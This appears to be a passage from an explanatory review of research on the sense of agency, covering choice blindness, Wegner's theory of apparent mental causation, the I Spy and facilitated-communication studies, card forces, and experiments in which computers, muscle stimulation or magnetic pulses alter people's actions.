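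The experiments support the first step of the loop, in which accepting a swap changes a person's preference. The evidence that this change makes a second swap harder to notice is indirect. People in the moral survey and the Lund experiments caught more swaps when their original opinion was strong, so someone whose opinion has weakened might catch fewer. But in the Swedish election survey, people were no more likely to correct the experimenter's large changes to their answers than his small ones. Catching one swap can also make a person more watchful, which would break the loop.

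None of these experiments measured the loop. Johansson and colleagues gave people a second round of choices between the same faces without swapping any, so they measured how a false belief carried over once. The Singapore experiment had five swaps per person, each with a different pair of faces. Strandberg and colleagues showed each false answer once and left the effect of reinforcing it to future work.

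Whether such a loop would keep growing or level off depends on how much of each shift fades before the next swap. Suppose, as an illustration, that Nadia's opinion starts at 80 on a 100-point scale and the false answer is always 30. Each time she accepts it, her opinion moves halfway towards it, and then half of her total shift from 80 fades. The first swap takes her to 55, and she drifts back to about 68. The second takes her to 49, and she drifts back to about 64. After that she keeps returning to about 63, still on her original side of the midpoint.

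If nothing faded, she would go from 80 to 55, 43 and 36, and end up close to 30. People who gave no reasons lost roughly half of their shift in opinion within a week, while those who gave reasons lost about a third. With a third fading, Nadia would level off at about 55, barely on her original side. Daily swaps would leave less time for fading, as would conversations in which she repeated her new reasons. These estimates also assume that she never notices a swap and that her old opinion keeps pulling her back with the same force, which nobody has tested.

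Software that learns from what people accept could strengthen the loop, although this too is an inference. Suppose an AI shopping agent orders decaffeinated coffee for Daniel by mistake, and he assumes he asked for it. The agent records that he kept it and orders it again. Both his taste and the agent's record of it may now be shifting towards decaf, and the record, unlike his taste, would not fade by itself. To measure the effect on people, researchers would have to swap each participant's answer to the same question several times and compare the results with those of people whose answers were swapped only once.

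## Can the feeling of having willed an action be false?

A man who accepts the wrong photograph in a choice blindness experiment is still right that he pointed at one. Daniel Wegner thought people could be wrong even about whether they had willed an action. They might feel that they had willed a movement someone else made, or that a movement of their own came from elsewhere. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, argued that people infer their own will rather than perceive it directly. People notice a thought about an action, then the action, and conclude that the thought caused it. This inference produces the feeling of having willed the action, and it can be mistaken like any other inference about cause and effect.

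### A thought and then an action

Wegner and Wheatley ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think a certain branch is about to move, and it does. The same thing happens a little later. You would probably start to feel that you were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley think people are in much the same position with their own arms and legs. They think of what an arm will do, see the arm do it, and conclude that they willed the movement.

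The feeling of having willed an action depends on three conditions, which Wegner and Wheatley call priority, consistency and exclusivity. Priority means that the thought comes shortly before the action. If a tree branch moved before you thought about it, your thought would only be an observation. Consistency means that the thought fits the action. If you thought about the branch moving and a nearby chicken fell over, you would not feel responsible. Exclusivity means that the thought seems to be the only cause. If you saw a lumberjack moving the branch, you would not feel that you had moved it.

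Wegner and Wheatley could only estimate how soon an action must follow the thought of it for people to feel that they willed it. Their lower estimate was about three seconds, roughly how long people see an ambiguous drawing one way before it flips to the other. Their higher estimate was about 30 seconds, the longest people can hold something in short-term memory without repeating it to themselves. On this account, a woman who imagines tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets about it, and then does it at a dinner days later would not feel that she had willed it.

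The theory may also explain why people sometimes move objects without feeling that they are doing it. People who search for water with a forked stick often say that the stick moves by itself. Slight wrist movements can flip it up or down, but the holder can't easily predict which way, so no earlier thought matches the movement. Wegner (2003), in *The mind's best trick*, recalls the Victorian fashion for table turning, in which people sat with their hands on a table and waited for spirits to move it. The physicist Michael Faraday put force-measuring devices between their hands and the table and found that the sitters were pushing it.

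Wegner and Wheatley also suggested that conscious thoughts may not cause actions. Unconscious processes may produce both the thought of raising an arm and the movement itself, just as low air pressure both makes a barometer fall and brings a storm. Their experiment could test how the feeling of will arises, but not whether thoughts cause actions.

### The "I Spy" study

Fifty-one students at the University of Virginia each took part with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The two sat facing each other, with their fingertips on a small board fixed to the top of a computer mouse, and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys from the children's book *I Spy*. About every 30 seconds, the student heard ten seconds of music as a signal to stop the cursor. After each stop, the student marked a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to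 "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark into a percentage.

The student also heard words such as "swan" through headphones, supposedly as a mild distraction, and believed that the partner was hearing different words. In fact the partner heard only instructions, which on four trials were to steer the cursor to a particular toy and stop there. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials, the partner let the student decide where to stop.

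Students rated the forced stops 52% intended on average and the free stops 56%. Their ratings of forced stops averaged roughly 60% when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop, and roughly 45% when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after, as the priority condition predicts.

Hearing a toy's name might have led students to steer towards it themselves, so Wegner and Wheatley checked the free stops. Students stopped an average of 7.60 cm from a toy in the picture when they had just heard its name, and 7.83 cm from the same toys when they had heard a word for something that wasn't there. The difference was not significant, so the study found no clear evidence that hearing a word by itself drew students to the toy.

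The experiment produced few usable answers. Partners could not always force the stop, because the cursor was sometimes too far from the toy or already sliding past it. The researchers left out those trials, along with stops that ended nearer to another toy. This left 27 to 40 answers at each of the four timings, and only eight students had usable answers at all four. The rise and fall in the ratings was statistically significant, but if timing made no difference, a pattern at least that strong would turn up about three times in a hundred.

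The analysis also assumed that answers were missing at random, which may be wrong. A partner would have found it hardest to force a stop when the student was pulling the other way, and that student would be unlikely to say that they had intended the stop. Leaving out such trials could have raised the average rating. It could also have exaggerated the effect of timing if students resisted less when they had just heard the toy's name.

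No direct replication of the I Spy study appears to have been published. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a 2018 review, lists it among "a few empirical studies" that give some support to Wegner's view, and related experiments point in the same direction. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, by Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, people were more likely to believe they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the researchers had first led them to think badly of that person. However, that result concerns a belief about a distant effect, not the feeling of moving one's own hand.

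Wegner's "helping hands" experiment came closer to that feeling. Participants looked in a mirror, where another person's arms, placed under theirs, appeared to be their own. They felt more control over a movement when they heard a command for it, such as "make the OK sign", just before the arms carried it out. But Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, points out that their ratings of control rose by only about one point on a seven-point scale and stayed below three on average. People felt slightly more involved in the movements, but most did not feel that they had made them.

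### What were the students rating?

The 56% rating for free stops is surprisingly low. The students were supposed to be making these stops themselves, so if 100% meant "I intended to make the stop", the ratings should have been close to 100%. The philosopher Sven Walter concluded that students did not experience even the free stops as fully intended.

Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, suggests that the students were judging a joint action. Each student shared a mouse with a partner, and both pushed at times and gave way at others. Because a student could not tell whether the partner was steering or just following, they could not tell how much they had contributed themselves. When asked how much they had intended a stop, they may have reported how much their own hand had done instead.

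Reimer compares the I Spy study with a mistake Wegner once made in a toy shop. Wegner was moving the joystick of a video game and thought he was controlling a monkey on the screen, until he realised that the machine was only playing its demonstration. Critics replied that he had moved the joystick and was wrong only about its effect on the monkey. Reimer thinks the students in the study likewise knew that they were moving their hands but misjudged their effect on the cursor.

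This explains the middling ratings well, but it doesn't explain as easily why the timing of a word should matter. Timing may have mattered because the students often searched the picture for toys they had heard named, as they told the researchers afterwards. A student who had just spotted the swan might have pushed a little, or stopped resisting, when the cursor drifted towards it, and would then have been partly right to say the stop was intended. The check on free stops doesn't rule this out, because on those trials nobody else was moving the cursor to the toy.

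Students may also have reasoned their way to the rating. They believed their partner had not heard the word "swan", so if the cursor stopped on the swan a second after they heard it, they could sensibly conclude from this false information that they were the more likely cause, without any feeling of having willed the stop. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a well-timed thought increases the credit people take for a shared movement, but much weaker evidence that it makes them feel they willed something they had no part in.

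### Disowning one's own actions

People can also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognize an action as their own. In facilitated communication, a method devised by the teacher Rosemary Crossley, a helper supports the hand of someone with a condition such as autism or cerebral palsy while that person types. People who had never spoken seemed to produce whole sentences and even long reports. Researchers played different questions through headphones to the helper and the person being helped, and the typed answers matched the helper's questions. The helpers had been writing the messages without knowing it.

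*Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) investigates how a helper's knowledge gets into the typing and why the helper then credits someone else. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof but was responding to tiny movements by its trainer.

To study how knowledge influences answers that are meant to be random, researchers asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. The students still got 82% right on easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and 54% on hard ones. They estimated that they had answered 70% of all the questions correctly, close to the actual 74%. They were therefore mostly aware that their knowledge was influencing their answers, even though they had not managed to stop it.

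In another experiment, 19 students tried to "read" the finger movements of a partner. Each student put two fingers on the "yes" and "no" keys, and the partner, who was working for the researchers, rested two fingers on top of them. The student believed that both of them were hearing the same questions, but the partner heard only the question numbers and a prompt to answer. The students got 87% of the 20 easy questions right. When the researchers asked whose influence had produced the answers, the students credited 36% of it on average to the partner, and six of them credited the partner with more than half. (Wegner and Wheatley had earlier given this figure as 37%, citing an unpublished manuscript.)

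The students credited themselves with nearly two thirds of the influence, so they had not completely lost track of their own part. They also had some reason to credit the partner. The experimenter had introduced facilitated communication as a popular technique and encouraged them to answer even if they felt nothing, because they might be picking something up unconsciously. A student who believed this might well credit the partner with a third of the answers, regardless of how the typing had felt.

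Participants' belief in facilitated communication strongly affected how much credit they gave their partner. In a further experiment, 66 students first watched a film that either presented the method as a success or debunked it. Those who saw the favourable film credited their partner with 41% of the influence, compared with 24% for those who saw the debunking one. They were also more likely to report that they had felt the other person's finger move just before they answered. But both groups answered the easy questions equally well, so the film changed how they explained their answers, not how they produced them. The 24% may overestimate how much influence people still credit to a partner after debunking, because the experimenter told that group the method might still work with people who had no disability.

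Something similar could happen when people consult a chatbot, although none of these studies involved an AI. Suppose Hanna asks an AI whether she should leave her job, and her wording makes it obvious which answer she wants. If the AI agrees, she may take its reply as independent advice when it largely repeats her own opinion. If the results carry over, the more she believes in the AI, the more credit she will give it, whether or not it added anything.

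People who disown an action are sometimes right. In alien hand syndrome, which can follow brain damage, one hand seems to act on its own. One patient's left hand grabbed nearby objects, pulled at her clothes and even gripped her throat while she slept, so she went to bed with the arm tied. She did not deny that the hand was hers, but said she was not directing it. Nahmias argues that patients like her are right, because they never formed an intention to make the movement.

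### Forced cards

Magicians can force a card by influencing the spectator's choice, for example by holding that card nearest to the spectator's fingers. They can also flick through the deck and ask the spectator to pick a card they see, while showing one card for slightly longer than the others. In one experiment, 98% of people chose that card and felt they had chosen freely. Other forcing techniques don't influence the choice, but make it irrelevant to the outcome.

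Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, studied a card trick called the Criss-Cross force. The spectator cuts the deck anywhere, and the magician lays the bottom half crosswise on the top half. After a moment, the magician lifts the upper packet and tells the spectator to take "their" card from the packet underneath. That packet is the original top half of the deck, so the spectator gets the card that was on top before the cut, no matter where they cut.

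The researchers performed the trick on 30 people in a university café. For another 30, they put the two halves of the deck together the other way round, so that each person really got the card they had cut to. Only two of the 30 people given a forced card worked out what had happened. Both groups felt about equally in control of which card they got, with an average rating of 47 out of 100. The data were nearly four times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did, which is moderate evidence that people could not tell the difference.

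In the cross-cut force, a spectator cuts the deck, the magician lays one half crosswise on the other, and the spectator then takes the original top card, believing it is the one they cut to. Pailhès and Kuhn found that the trick worked just as well without the delay before the spectator takes the card and the distraction during that delay, which 91 magicians had rated as its most important parts. In another experiment, they numbered the backs of the cards so that people could see they were being handed the original top card. Only five of 30 people worked it out, compared with 14 of 30 when the researchers left out the cross and simply pointed to the original top card after the cut. Pailhès and Kuhn think that people replace an unfamiliar sequence of moves with the ordinary one they expect, in which you get the card you cut to.

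The ratings of control are hard to interpret. Some participants gave low ratings because the experimenter had told them which card to take, or because they couldn't see its face, not because they suspected a trick. But those who worked out the trick reported less control than those who didn't, which suggests that people judged their control partly by what they believed the cut had done. Wegner's theory predicts this because it holds that the feeling of having willed an action is a conclusion about what caused it.

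With a forced card, as with a swapped photograph, the person did perform the action and is wrong only about what it led to. However, swapping a photograph takes sleight of hand, while the Criss-Cross force happens in full view. The spectators also had no preference among the face-down cards, so they had little reason to check which one they got.

### Prediction and inference

The comparator model, in which an act feels like one's own when its outcome matches the brain's prediction, grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) explains where the prediction comes from. When Leila reaches for a cup, her brain sends a command to her muscles and keeps a copy, which it uses to predict how her arm will move and what she will see and feel. It compares this prediction with the feedback from her senses. The model also explains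 why people can't tickle themselves. The brain predicts the touch and dampens the sensation.

In Wegner's theory, the system that controls movement plays almost no role in the feeling of having willed an action. The theory easily explains why someone might feel responsible for a voodoo hex, which involves no relevant movement to predict. But it has trouble with the dampened touch, because a conclusion people reach after an event doesn't easily explain a weaker sensation during it. A 2026 review, *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, raises the same difficulty. The comparator model also has problems. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) challenges it with a cursor experiment in which people's sense of control followed their goals and not the predictions that the model describes.

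The comparator model and Wegner's theory may partly be about different things. Moore distinguishes the background feeling of being in control, which people have without thinking about it, from the judgement "I did that", which they reach when the question comes up. Someone alone in a room might be surprised when a lamp goes on and not feel that they did it, but still conclude that they must have touched the switch. The comparator model fits the background feeling better, and Wegner's theory fits the judgement. In the I Spy and finger-reading experiments, the researchers asked people for a judgement.

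Moore and his colleagues also found evidence that the brain uses both predictions and actual outcomes in forming the sense of agency. When people press a key and a tone follows, they perceive the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier. Researchers use this shift as an indirect sign of the sense of agency because it occurs with voluntary actions. When a tone was very likely to follow the press, the shift occurred even on trials without a tone, so prediction was enough. When a tone was unlikely, the shift occurred only if the tone sounded, so the outcome must have affected the experience afterwards.

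On this basis they proposed that the brain combines several cues to agency, such as signals from the muscles, what the person sees and what they were thinking about, and relies most on whichever is most reliable. With two cues, the idea looks like this:

sense of agency = weight × evidence from movement + (1 − weight) × evidence from context

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the movement cue scores 0.3 because the hand did not move quite as the person intended, and the context cue scores 0.9 because the person had just been thinking about the result. If the movement signals are clear and get a weight of 0.8, the sense of agency comes to 0.42. If they are muddled and get a weight of 0.3, it rises to 0.72. Moore cites a study in which people with schizophrenia, whose predictions about their own movements are unreliable, relied more than others on what they saw, as the theory would predict.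 But he says the theory needs more thorough testing.

According to *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?*, magicians work from the hypothesis that the feeling of free choice comes in degrees and is a weighted combination of factors, which a performer can adjust.

If the cue-weighing theory is right, Wegner's experiments created the conditions in which people's thoughts would mislead them most. The students shared a mouse, saw another person's arms in place of their own, or had someone else's fingers resting on theirs, so their own movements were a poor guide to who was acting. Someone pouring tea alone has much better information, and the experiments don't show that this person's sense of agency is just as easy to fool.

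The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a patient, Christina, who had lost the sense of where her body was and learned to move by watching her limbs. Nahmias points out that her intentions came before her movements, matched them and were their only apparent cause, so she met all three of Wegner's conditions. Yet she did not feel like the source of her movements and said that something at her centre had been scooped out. Wegner's conditions therefore don't seem to be enough for a normal sense of agency in bodily movement. They may not be necessary either, since a guitarist playing a fast passage doesn't think of each note beforehand but still feels that she is the one playing.

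### Is conscious will always an illusion?

In *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, Wegner wrote that our sense of being conscious agents involves "being technically wrong all the time". Nahmias replies that an experience is an illusion only if it presents something as having a feature that the thing lacks. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of the same length look unequal. Anyone who calls conscious will an illusion therefore has to say what the experience of willing presents as true and show that it is false.

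One reading, for which Nahmias refers to the philosopher Tim Bayne, is that people experience themselves as a soul-like self that steers the body from outside the chain of physical causes. Such an experience would probably be false, but Nahmias doubts that people's experience is that elaborate, and experiments with voodoo hexes and shared computer mice would be the wrong evidence anyway. Another reading is that people feel they can never be wrong about why they act. But people often admit that they did something without knowing why, so this reading seems wrong too.

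The most plausible reading is that people experience their intentions as causing their actions. They don't experience the neural activity in between, but Nahmias says this makes the experience incomplete, not false. Someone watching one billiard ball strike another doesn't see the molecules either, but is still right that the first ball moved the second. The experience would be an illusion only if the brain processes behind conscious intentions were cut off from those that produce actions. Wegner's diagram of his theory shows them this way, but Nahmias argues that only evidence from the brain could support it.

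People can claim movements they didn't make, so the sense of agency can arise without its usual cause. These unusual cases can't establish that intentions never cause actions. A hologram can make someone see an orange that isn't there, but that doesn't mean oranges never cause people to see oranges. Intentions may still cause most actions.

Wegner wrote that "it has to be one way or the other": either conscious will causes most actions and those without a sense of will are exceptions, or an unconscious system produces our actions and the ones that feel willed are exceptions, with the feeling added on. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, sees no reason to accept this choice, because many actions could come from conscious and unconscious processes working together. A driver who decides to turn left doesn't consciously work out how far to turn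 the wheel, but the decision may still be one of the causes of the turn.

Wegner also relied on experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. People flexed a wrist whenever they liked and reported when they had first felt the intention to move. Brain activity began to build up about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but by their reports the intention came only about 200 milliseconds before it. Wegner took this as a sign that the brain had started the action before the person willed it.

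Mele has two main answers. The first is that even if unconscious activity causes an intention, the intention can still cause the movement, just as a burning fuse sets off a firecracker even though a match lit the fuse. The second is that choosing when to flex a wrist is a poor model for decisions in general. No moment is better than another, so there is nothing to think about, unlike when someone decides whether to take a job or cheat on their taxes.

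Mele argues that a person's conscious decision to move the wrist could still be relevant even if the wrist would have moved without it. Similarly, if Billy's sister drives him to work, she is a cause of his arriving at noon, even if his brother would otherwise have got him there at the same time. Mele also cites research on people who decide in advance when and where to act, which he considers impressive evidence that conscious intentions sometimes affect actions.

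Wegner's own position was less consistent than his book's title suggests. In 1999, he and Wheatley called it an error to believe that our conscious thoughts cause our actions. Four years later, in *The mind's best trick*, Wegner asked whether his findings meant that conscious thought does not cause action, and answered, "It does not mean this at all." He said that scientific research must determine whether it does, and that the feeling of will is only a "rough-and-ready guide". His experiments support this milder claim much better, though they reveal little about how often the feeling is wrong in ordinary life.

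Even if the stronger claim were true of thoughts just before an action, it would not cover earlier plans. Nahmias distinguishes the intention to do something now from the intention to do it later. Someone who decides to fetch a beer from the fridge may walk there without consciously intending each step, but the decision still explains why they went. He therefore thinks people could be wrong about what set off a particular movement and still be right that they authored what they did. They could also be wrong about where the plan came from, like someone who remembers a recommended restaurant as their own idea.

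## Do people claim actions that a machine altered or produced?

In Wegner's experiments, another person pushed the mouse or supplied the arms, so nobody could measure how much each person contributed. A computer can record exactly what someone's hand does and then change only the result. It can also spoil the movement and still deliver the right result, which no card trick can do.

### The right face after the wrong movement

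Vogel, Hall and Johansson tried this together with James Moore, who had co-written the critical commentary on the 2006 face experiment. In *The right face at the wrong place*, 80 people chose the more attractive face from each of 38 pairs. The two faces appeared on a screen for three seconds, one above the other, and then pictures of playing cards covered them. Participants quickly moved the cursor to the card hiding the face they preferred. Half a second later, a face appeared there for six seconds, supposedly the one they had chosen. Participants then picked from a list the feature that had mattered most, or pressed a button that read "I actually prefer the other face".

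The computer interfered with six of the 38 choices. In two, it exchanged the faces behind the cards, as in an ordinary swap. In another two, it waited until the cursor had covered a third of the distance, worked out which card the participant was heading for, and steered the cursor to the other card, where the rejected face appeared. In the last two, it did both, so the cursor went to the wrong card but revealed the face the participant wanted.

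The table shows how often participants pressed the button to say that they preferred the other face.

| | Cursor went where they aimed | Computer dragged the cursor away |
|---|---|---|
| The face they wanted appeared | 1.6% | 59% |
| The other face appeared | 23% | 73% |

People accepted 77% of swapped faces when the cursor moved normally, but only 27% when it was dragged off course. When the cursor was dragged but the right face appeared, they rejected it more than half the time. Dragging the cursor raised the rejection rate by 50 to 57 percentage points, depending on which face appeared, while showing the wrong face raised it by only 14 to 21. If people judged a result only by whether it matched what they wanted, as the comparator model suggests, they would have accepted nearly all the right faces.

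People who pressed the button rated their confidence at 6.4 out of 7 on average, and they were no less confident when they had rejected the face they wanted. When they chose between the same pairs again at the end, they were about 2.6 times less likely to pick a face they had wrongly rejected. That figure is imprecise, and people with a weak preference may have been more likely both to reject a face and to change their minds. The researchers found no clear change in preference after ordinary swaps, unlike in their 2013 experiment, but each person saw only two of these swaps.

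### Why a wrong movement stands out

People notice a missing stair at once, but may reach the kitchen and forget what they came for. The brain predicts movements in detail from moment to moment, so it can quickly register a deviation. It may have no equally precise prediction of a face that someone saw for three seconds and slightly preferred. Vogel and his colleagues suggest that people only occasionally check whether they got what they wanted, and otherwise take a successful movement as a sign that they did.

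This result could fit the idea that the brain weighs several cues to agency, if movement signals are more precise than the memory of a face and so count for more. People may instead follow a simple rule, such as "if my cursor went to the wrong place, this cannot be my choice". Vogel's team proposes testing the two explanations by varying the size of the cursor's deviation. Larger deviations should sway people more if they weigh the cues, whereas any deviation they can detect should have its full effect if they follow a rule. The existing data weakly suggest a rule, because mistaken judgements became faster during the session while correct ones became slower, but the researchers call this evidence inconclusive.

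Such a rule would be sensible, because in the 32 choices the computer left alone, the face always stayed where the participant had last seen it. Suppose Oskar wants the upper face and sees his cursor land on the lower card. He has good reason to expect the wrong face there, so he will reject it unless he recognises it. The 59% may therefore reflect poor memory for faces as much as the effect of a movement error, especially since the researchers had paired faces that looked fairly similar.

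The experiment also can't separate what participants felt from what they saw. They felt their hand go one way while the cursor went another, but they also saw the cursor finish in the wrong place. Someone who only watched a recording might have rejected many of the same faces. Some participants may also have pressed the button just because the cursor had gone to the wrong place, since they had no other way to complain. But annoyance alone doesn't easily explain why they later chose the face less often.

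Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In 1998, Fourneret and Jeannerod asked people to move a stylus to a target while watching its path on a screen, with their hand hidden from view. The researchers distorted the displayed path, so people had to steer off course to make it look right. They did this apparently without realising it, as long as they reached the target. Vogel's team attributes the difference to the task, because a person aiming at a target knows exactly what counts as success and can see it, while a person choosing a face has only their own preference to check against.

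### Typists and their corrected mistakes

Typists also have a clear standard, because they can see whether the word is right. According to *The right face at the wrong place*, Logan and Crump (2010) asked skilled typists to copy single words and secretly altered what appeared on the screen, correcting some of the typists' mistakes and inserting mistakes into some correctly typed words. The typists took credit for the corrections and accepted blame for the inserted mistakes.

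However, typists slowed down after a real mistake, even one that the computer had corrected on the screen, but not after a mistake that the computer had inserted. Logan and Crump concluded that typists monitor their typing with an inner loop, which follows the keystrokes, and an outer loop, which checks whether the right word has come out. The judgement "I typed that" came from the outer loop, which relied on the screen.

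A wrong movement therefore doesn't always affect people's judgement of whether they caused the result. The typists' hands responded to the slip, but the typists still believed the screen. A dragged cursor may be harder to overlook because it visibly moves in the wrong direction, whereas a keystroke is brief and the screen shows only its result. Typists also make mistakes often, so an error on the screen could plausibly be their own.

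Something similar probably happens when a phone silently corrects a misspelt word. A person who glances at the corrected message may think they type better than they do. This error of authorship is small, because they did choose the word. The error is larger if the phone substitutes a different word that also makes sense.

### Hearing oneself say another word

Speakers can mistake a substituted word for their own. *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to make people say one word while hearing themselves say another.

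Participants wore headphones that blocked much of the outside sound and took the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and ignore the word itself. If the word "green" appears in grey letters, the right answer is "grey". The researchers secretly recorded each participant saying the Swedish words for grey and green, *grå* and *grön*. Later, when the participant said one of these words, the equipment blocked the sound and played the recording of the other. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. The researchers planned four of these swaps in each participant's 250-word test.

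The analysis covered 78 people. When the timing of the recording matched the spoken word to within 5 to 20 milliseconds, participants detected only 32% of the exchanges, even counting vague suspicions and reports made after they heard about the trick. When the timing was worse, they detected nearly twice as many. In 85% of the exchanges they missed, they treated the inserted word as one they had said. Some answered the question with the word they had heard, and others corrected themselves as if they had made a slip. On trials without an exchange, they almost always repeated what they had really said, so they were paying attention.

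The detection rate depends heavily on which trials are counted. The team left out every trial after a participant's first detection, which removed 129 of the 284 usable exchanges. In a comment, Meekings and colleagues included those trials and got 73%. Lind et al. (2015) replied in *Auditory feedback is used for self-comprehension* that someone who has caught one exchange listens for the next, which people don't do in ordinary conversation. They also reported that participants detected 38% of the exchanges on their first manipulated trial, though half of those were badly timed. The 38% is probably the best figure for unsuspecting speakers, because it counts each person once and excludes nobody for detecting an exchange.

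Speakers who missed an exchange could feel their mouths forming the right word and could hear some of their real voice through the bones of the skull. They still claimed the wrong word, which seems to conflict with the dragged cursor result. The size of the error may explain the difference. The two Swedish words begin with the same consonants and differ mainly in the vowel and a final *n*, whereas the cursor went down when the participant had aimed up.

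The inserted word was also plausible because it was always the word that the letters spelled, which is the mistake people tend to make on the Stroop test. A participant who saw "green" and heard herself say "green" could easily believe she had made that mistake. Lind et al. argue that the test made the trick easier to catch, because participants had just seen the right answer and knew they rarely went wrong (they made mistakes on only about 2% of words). Both points can be true, since participants had good reason to think they had said "grey", but the recording sounded like a familiar mistake.

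Meekings and colleagues also objected that a voice in headphones doesn't sound like one's own voice in ordinary speech. The Lund team replied that a better imitation would presumably have fooled more people.

Lind and colleagues conclude that people partly learn what they have said by listening to it. The experiment supports this for single words that sound alike, but it doesn't test whether people would accept a whole sentence that expressed a different thought as their own. The technique could not easily produce such a sentence, because it relies on knowing in advance what the speaker will say.

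### A finger that moves early

In all these experiments, people moved their own hands or mouths and the computer changed what followed. Electrical muscle stimulation changes the movement itself by sending a current through electrodes on the skin to make a muscle contract. People usually feel that something else has moved them. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, asked whether this feeling would fade if the device made a movement the person was already about to make.

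Twelve people tapped a touch screen with their ring finger as soon as a target appeared. On each of 50 trials, an electric current flexed the finger at a random moment, from 200 milliseconds before the target appeared to 400 milliseconds after it. Two motors made the arm vibrate to mask the tingling of the current. After each tap, participants rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

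When the current came at the same moment as the target, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, close to the time at which people would have tapped anyway, the rating was 6.8, but the device saved no time. The researchers fitted a curve to the results between these extremes. Written so that felt agency runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the device saves more time, it is:

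felt agency = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (milliseconds saved − 77.6)))

The curve gives 0.79 with no time saved, 0.49 with 80 milliseconds saved and 0.20 with 160 milliseconds saved. The researchers recommended 80 milliseconds as the best compromise between speed and agency, although people at this setting are only about halfway up the scale on their own curve. The abstract's claim that the method avoids "fully compromising" agency is therefore more accurate than the subtitle's claim of faster reactions "Without Compromising Agency".

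A second experiment, with 12 other people, tested what produced the remaining sense of agency. When participants tapped by themselves and the current only made their skin tingle, the average rating was 6.4. When they relaxed and let the current move the finger, it was 1.1. When they tried to tap and the current moved the finger about 80 milliseconds early, the rating was in between. The finger moved about as fast whether or not they were trying to tap, so the current produced the movement, and their intention to tap raised the rating.

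People will therefore take some credit for a movement that a machine made, if it happens close to when they would have made it. One participant said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the current on the taps rated 7. This is a limited kind of illusory authorship, because the person wanted the movement and would have made it a fraction of a second later. *A Comprehensive Survey of Electrical Stimulation Haptic Feedback in Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) reports the same pattern, in which people attribute a movement to themselves when it matches their expectations and to something else when it doesn't.

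Kasahara and colleagues gave participants nothing to choose, because people tend to find reasons for a choice after making it. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) added a simple decision. Twelve people had to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. In one condition, a device used an electric current to contract the muscle at a preset time, whichever light came on. In the other, it did so only after a forearm sensor detected the electrical activity that precedes a muscle's contraction. The current contracts a muscle faster than the brain's command does, so in a simpler tapping test the second method still made people about 23 milliseconds faster than they were without help.

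Participants rated how much they felt in control, from 1 to 7.

| | Green light (tap) | Red light (keep still) |
|---|---|---|
| Current at a preset time | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Current triggered by the person's own muscle | 5.3 | 6.1 |

With the preset current, participants could rarely resist on red trials, so their finger tapped even though they had decided not to tap. They recognised that the machine had caused the movement. One said it was completely involuntary. Another stopped paying attention, which would matter in a device that people are supposed to supervise.

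On most of the trials behind the 6.1 rating, the device correctly did nothing and people were rating their own stillness, so the rating is less impressive than it looks. The comparison on green trials is more relevant, and there people felt more in control of a tap when the device had waited for their muscle, although the device still did part of the work. After trying the device in a game and to catch falling pens, seven of the 12 people described a kind of collaboration, and one credited 40% to the device and 60% to "my brain".

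People notice when a device moves their finger against their decision, but when it assists a movement they intended, they can take some credit for what the device did. Neither study tested a device that changed which of two actions a person took when either would have felt natural.

### Can a magnet change which hand someone moves?

If an outside influence alters a choice before the body begins to move, the person will carry out the altered choice normally. Brasil-Neto et al. (1992) appeared to show this in *Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task*. They held a magnetic coil near the scalp, where a brief pulse excites the neurons underneath, and asked people to move whichever hand they liked. Responses within 200 milliseconds more often used the hand opposite the stimulated side of the motor cortex, which that side controls. Slower responses showed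 no bias. The researchers reported that participants were unaware of the bias, and concluded that an outside influence can affect the preparation of a movement without disturbing the feeling of having willed it.

The result has not held up well. Mark Hallett, who had worked on the 1992 study, tried to repeat it with two colleagues. In *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection* (2003), Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett point out that the earlier team moved a coil to each spot before the pulse, so participants knew which side was coming, which could have swayed them. Responses fast enough to show the bias also made up only 7% of the trials that stimulated the motor cortex, and less than 2% of the others.

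In their own version, six people had a coil for each side of the head, and the pulse came from either side at random. On half the trials, the researchers fired the coil in the air, at least five centimetres from the scalp, so that it clicked without stimulating the brain. Among fast responses, people moved the hand opposite the coil about 45% of the time in both conditions (53 of 119 after real stimulation and 62 of 137 after a click in the air). Stronger pulses didn't change which hand people moved either, but they slowed people down so much that few fast responses remained. With 119 responses, chance could shift the percentage by about nine points either way, so the result is evidence against a strong bias towards the opposite hand but doesn't rule out a slight one.

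Sohn and colleagues also failed to replicate a 1990 finding by Ammon and Gandevia that the direction of the current in a large round coil affected which hand people chose. Sohn's participants chose their right hand 57% of the time with the current flowing one way and 53% with it flowing the other. All of them were right-handed, which probably explains why they chose that hand slightly more often.

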